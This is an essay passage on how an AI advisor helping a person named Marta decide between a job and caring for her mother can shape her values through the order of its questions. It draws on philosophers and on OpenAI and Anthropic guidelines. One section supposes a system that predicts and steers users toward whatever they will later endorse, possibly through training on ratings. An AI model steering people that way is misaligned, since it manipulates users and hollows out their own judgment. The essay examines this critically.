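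There is little evidence on how well the code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports an early attempt to apply it with two managers of oyster habitats, who practised the judgments on a familiar decision before turning to their real problem. Their final weights seemed free of the prominence effect, which favours the most important attribute. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that the procedure works in general.

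Some of the code would carry over to conversation. An AI system could have Marta list her concerns before it offers any of its own, point out answers that conflict, and tell her how small a change in weight would reverse the result. But survey designers write their questions beforehand, so critics can inspect them, whereas an AI system writes its questions during the conversation. Developers would therefore have to write a code that governs the system's procedure instead of its wording. Full decision analysis is also hard work, and Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that some people find it repugnant to put numbers on values, as Marta might if asked to give her mother 60 points.

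A building code rules out unsafe houses but allows many different designs. Similarly, a conversation could meet every requirement above whether it began with what Marta would regret or with what she was hoping for when she applied.

### Manipulation and disclosure

Most people would accept that an advisor may influence them but not manipulate them. The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should follow the person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, someone manipulates another person when they try to move one of that person's levers away from the setting the manipulator considers ideal. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), writing about online platforms, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person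 makes decisions.

Suppose an advisor sincerely believes that daughters should stay near their mothers, and therefore asks Marta about regret first. By Noggle's standard this isn't manipulation, because the advisor is trying to move her towards what it considers the right setting. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's standard it would be manipulation if the advisor hid what it was doing. Neither standard easily covers unintended influence, such as when non-directive chatbots moved people towards personal success, though the effect on Marta would be the same if someone had planned it. A ban on manipulation rules out dishonest advisors, but it gives an honest one no basis for choosing which question to ask first, since Marta's regrets and hopes are both relevant.

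Disclosure goes further, because it gives the person a chance to object even to an influence that nobody planned. The main objection is that knowing about an influence often doesn't stop it. Seriously ill patients who learned that someone had ticked a box on their form in advance almost never changed their answer, and Rahman and colleagues cite research in which a language model remained persuasive after disclosure. An advisor could therefore tell Marta that its questions may affect her, treat that as enough, and affect her just as much.

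Disclosure is more useful when it is specific enough for the person being advised to act on. "The order of my questions may influence you" gives her nothing to act on, but she could respond to "I asked what you would regret, and I could have asked what you were hoping for when you applied. Would you like to answer that too?" Even if disclosure fails to remove the influence, an advisor that would rather not disclose a method has reason to doubt it.

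### Endorsement that the process produced

Endorsement seems the natural test of an advisor's legitimacy, since a person's values are hers to accept or reject. Klingefjord and colleagues apply a version of this test to AI, calling the values used to train a model legitimate if the people it affects recognise and endorse them. They also report that participants felt their interviews clarified what mattered to them.

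The objection is that the conversation that shapes a person's values may also produce their endorsement of those values. Endorsement is evidence that the advisor got the values right only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to endorse mistaken ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the advisor led Marta to the ranking she would reach after long reflection. If she would endorse either that ranking or a mistaken one 95% of the time, her endorsement leaves the chance at 50%. If she would endorse a mistaken ranking only 40% of the time, her endorsement raises the chance to about 70%.

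If Chang is right that a person can commit herself when her reasons do not settle a choice, Marta's acceptance may make the ranking hers without being evidence of anything. But the acceptance must itself be hers, and the advisor's choice of question influenced it too. Klingefjord and colleagues list robustness separately from legitimacy. A robust process is hard for a well-resourced outsider to influence. Everyone might endorse the results of a process that is easy to steer, so their endorsement would not show whether someone had steered it.

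The philosopher John Christman (1991) applies the test to a value's history rather than to the value itself. He considers a desire a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to how it came about. This excludes many cases of indoctrination, where people would have objected if they had seen what was happening. The test works less well for Marta. If she considers the regret question on Friday, she will judge it by priorities that the question helped give her on Thursday, so it will probably seem very wise to her as she thinks about her mother's last years.

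Asking for her endorsement before the conversation avoids some of this problem. An advisor could tell her at the start that people who begin by discussing their regrets often put family first, while people who begin with their hopes often put work first, and then ask how she wants to proceed. Her answer would still depend on how the advisor explained this, but not on the questions whose influence is in doubt.

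### Agreement across procedures, and control

An advisor could also use several procedures and report only the results they share. A researcher applying this test to the study of deaths would report the ranking but not the dollar amounts. Similarly, if Marta says her mother matters a great deal whether she is choosing, naming a pay rise or imagining a friend in her position, the advisor can safely include that in the summary.

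This test has two weaknesses. Procedures can agree because they share a bias, which may be why the three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people in nearly the same direction. Procedures also agree mainly on the questions where people need help least. Marta doesn't need help to learn that she cares about her mother, and the procedures may well disagree on the question she does need help with. That disagreement would still be useful, because she would learn from it that the question is open.

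The remaining test is whether the person controls the process. Marta could choose the topics, reject the advisor's words, return to an earlier question and decide when to stop. Control matters even when it doesn't lead to a better answer, just as people want to choose their own doctor. But people can only control what they know about. Marta wouldn't think to ask for a different order of questions unless she knew the order mattered, and if the advisor offers her a menu, its designer has chosen the options. She could also use her control to get the answer she already wants, by avoiding anything that might make her feel guilty. But an advisor who objects to that is claiming to know better than she does what she should think about.

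### Sugden's case against true preferences

Several of these tests assume that the person has a true preference, which a good process would reach or at least protect. The economist Robert Sugden rejects this assumption. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticises economists who treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and hope to work out what the inner agent wants by correcting for the shell's errors. The three call this preference purification.

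A customer in a cafeteria might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, without making any mistake in reasoning. She knows what both are like, and whichever she sees first attracts her more. Even with unlimited intelligence, a perfect memory and complete self-control, she might still be more attracted to whichever came first, because better reasoning doesn't determine how much she should want cake. So removing her errors might not reveal an underlying ranking.

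In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. An advisor who took this view would try to widen Marta's options instead of looking for her true values. It might suggest asking the employer for another week, or for three days a week at home. Either would help her whichever choice she prefers, and the advisor could suggest it without a theory of her values.

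This is good advice, but it leaves out part of what Marta asked for. She wants help deciding what to want, and it doesn't help much to tell her that she should be free to have whatever she settles on. The advice also makes it harder to criticise an advisor who influences her wants for its own purposes. If every preference she acts on counts equally as hers, the complaint has to be about something other than the preference, such as secrecy or a conflict of interest. That may be the right basis for the complaint, since an advisor can be wrong to steer her even if she had no true preference for it to steer her away from.

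### Two orders, two answers

Suppose the advisor can predict the effect of each order of questions. It has talked to many people like Marta and arrived at these figures (invented for illustration).

| First question | Chance that she decides to stay | Chance that she endorses her decision a month later |
|---|---|---|
| What would you regret? | 80% | 95% |
| What were you hoping for when you applied? | 30% | 95% |

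The advisor has no stake in the outcome, and both questions are fair. It has to begin somehow.

The advisor could choose at random whether to start with regret or hope. Marta's chance of staying would then be 55%, and the advisor's own leanings would play no part. Randomising makes most sense for a system that talks to many people. If 10,000 people in Marta's position use it, always starting with regret would lead about 8,000 of them to stay, while always starting with hope would lead 3,000 to stay. A fixed order therefore decides the outcome for about 5,000 people, all in the same direction, and a random order avoids pushing the whole population one way. But it doesn't help Marta, who came for help in thinking and had one of the larger decisions of her life influenced by a coin toss she didn't know about. If she found out, she could reasonably ask why nobody had told her.

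Asking both questions seems better than asking only one, but the first answer can influence the second, so even a person who considers everything may reach a different conclusion depending on the order. The advisor can limit this by having Marta write down a ranking after each question, ideally on different days, and then compare the two. If they differ, she has learned that she hasn't settled this yet. This takes time, which she lacks on a Thursday night, and she may not get the relief she was hoping for.

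Disclosing the prediction is honest, but it also influences Marta. If the advisor tells her that she has an 80% chance of staying when they start with regret, she may take the figure as showing what she really wants, or decide to move just to prove it wrong. Telling her that the order of the questions matters, without saying in which direction, avoids part of this problem. The advisor could reasonably wait to offer the figures until she has answered both questions.

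If a person chooses the order of an advisor's questions without knowing how it affects her answer, she has no more control than if the order were random. If she does know, choosing the first question comes close to choosing the answer, so she still faces the decision she came with. That may be some progress, though, because someone who says "start with regret, I think I need to face that" has knowingly begun to take a position.

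The advisor could also decline to help. This would be right if it had a stake in the result, for instance if Marta's new employer had supplied the system. Otherwise declining is less neutral than it seems, because the recruiter will ring on Friday morning to talk about her future, or her aunt will ring to talk about her mother, and one of them will in effect choose which question Marta considers first. It makes more sense for the advisor to decline only part of the task. It could find out what a carer costs and how often the trains run, and let Marta weigh them herself.

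The most defensible course probably combines several of these. Before asking anything pointed, the advisor invites Marta to describe the situation and say which way she leans. It then asks both questions, has her record an answer to each, and explains why it asked both. If the answers differ, the summary gives both, with her own sentences under each, and leaves the ranking blank. She may then commit to one. The advisor will still have influenced her, but she will have seen the alternative it could have led her to.

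### Why better prediction makes it harder

A better advisor would not escape this dilemma. It would know Marta better and could predict more accurately where each path leads, but it couldn't work out from that which path she ought to take. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that a model can't determine which trade-offs to make between values through intelligence alone.

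Better prediction also turns a side effect into a choice. An advisor who doesn't know that the order matters does nothing wrong by starting with regret. Once it can predict that this makes Marta 50 percentage points more likely to stay, it knows that it is choosing between two likely futures for her. Using its usual order is still a choice, because it knows what effect that order has.

Endorsement also loses whatever value it had as a safeguard if an advisor can predict what Marta will endorse, because the advisor can look through many possible conversations and pick one that she will approve of. If 97% of people endorsed staying and 93% endorsed moving, a system that aimed for approval would steer everyone towards staying because of a four-point difference that might only reflect that staying is easier to explain to relatives. Training a model on its users' ratings could produce the same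 result without anyone planning it.

One clear benefit of prediction is that the advisor could identify the people who would give the same answer in either order, probably a majority for many questions, and help them without these precautions. It could then spend its time on the people whose answer depends on the order.

### When both sides consult the same advisor

Marta's brother, Andrés, lives half an hour from their mother and would have to take over if Marta left. They have argued about it, and he asks the same AI system what matters to him.

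Treating Marta and Andrés alike seems fair, so the system might ask them both the same questions in the same order. Suppose that starting with regret gives an 80% chance that Marta stays and a 60% chance that Andrés agrees to take over if she goes, while starting with hope gives 30% and 20%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that neither looks after their mother is 8% when the system starts with regret (0.2 × 0.4) and 56% when it starts with hope (0.7 × 0.8). Both orders treat the siblings equally, but they create very different risks for their mother, who has not spoken to the system.

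The system could also be even-handed and still make the quarrel worse. If it reflects each person's opening complaint, Marta will arrive at the next argument with a summary about loyalty and the years she has given, and Andrés with one about fairness and his own children. Each will think that an impartial advisor has taken their side. Or the system might lead both to the same compromise, and they would take their agreement as a sign that the compromise was right.

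Gregory and colleagues recommend something similar for groups who disagree about an environmental decision. Their analyst works out which weights cause the disagreement, then asks each group whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. They cite some encouraging evidence that decision analysis reduces disagreement between polarised groups. This is reasonable when the groups know that the analyst is talking to everyone and looking for common ground, but Marta and Andrés each believe the system is helping them alone.

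The advisor's role therefore matters. A mediator may nudge both sides towards a settlement because both have agreed to mediation, whereas a lawyer generally may not act for both sides of a dispute. An AI system that knows it is advising both sides should tell them, if it can do so without revealing what either has confided, and ask whether they want a mediator. If either refuses, it should not use what one has said to choose its questions for the other, though it can still give both the same facts about carers and costs. The system may not realise that the two conversations concern the same family, so the pattern in the example could arise without anyone knowing.

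### Artificial moral advisors

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather the relevant facts and work out what a person's own principles and values imply. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor would judge by the user's values instead of a single correct standard. They argue that it would strengthen people's autonomy by helping them act on their own principles with fewer lapses and prejudices.

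The proposal depends on getting the values right at the start. If the advisor records "loyalty first" after a question about regret, all its later advice will follow consistently from that entry. It might tell Marta to turn down a second job, and then a third, because of one conversation on a Thursday night. Because the advisor is consistent, an accident of wording would affect its advice for longer than it would affect a forgetful friend's.

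Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) object that a person who receives verdicts has little reason to think. They propose a Socratic assistant that asks for reasons, supplies missing facts, points out contradictions and unclear words, and leaves the conclusion to the user. This suits Marta better because the assistant should question the claim that her career can wait. But the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment influenced their users even though they also left the conclusion to them.

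Later work has made both proposals look more difficult. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. People's judgments moved towards whichever answer they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai (2024) warn that relying on moral advice can erode people's moral skills. They want advisors to inspire people to act well rather than tell them what to do. Such an advisor needn't supply a ranking. It could describe how other people have lived with a choice like Marta's, although it would still have to decide whose story to tell first.

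### What developers ask of their systems

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, describes models that help users make their own best decisions and don't steer them with an agenda. In its 2026 account, OpenAI says it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on morality for everyone. It also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good, which rules out an advisor's most obvious conflict of interest.

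The Model Spec says models should depart from objectivity only if someone explicitly tells them to, and OpenAI writes that such defaults should not "quietly drift based on vibes". Defaults for tone and style, however, may adapt to the conversation without anyone asking. The order of questions would presumably count as style, since starting with regret is no less objective than starting with hope. If so, the order may vary with the user's mood, although it could matter more to Marta than many of the things objectivity covers.

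According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an October 2025 update to the document discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, with examples about relationship advice. An update on 18 August 2026 added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. An advisor that followed both would encourage Marta to talk to her mother, and would admit that it can't tell from one conversation how Marta ranks her values.

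Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and help them reason for themselves. Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a system that talks to so many people can affect a whole society. One rule of thumb resembles the disclosure test. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. The constitution also accepts a person's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. One objection is that the reliance may have influenced the reflection.

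Both companies' rules are aimed mainly at a model that has an agenda or hides something. The advisor in Marta's dilemma does neither, and it could follow either set of rules and still lead her to whichever decision its first question favours. The rules also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It has published test scenarios to track the gap. A test that grades one reply at a time would pass both versions of Marta's conversation, because each question is fair and each summary fits what she wrote. To find the problem, a developer would have to run the same simulated user through both question orders and compare the final decisions.
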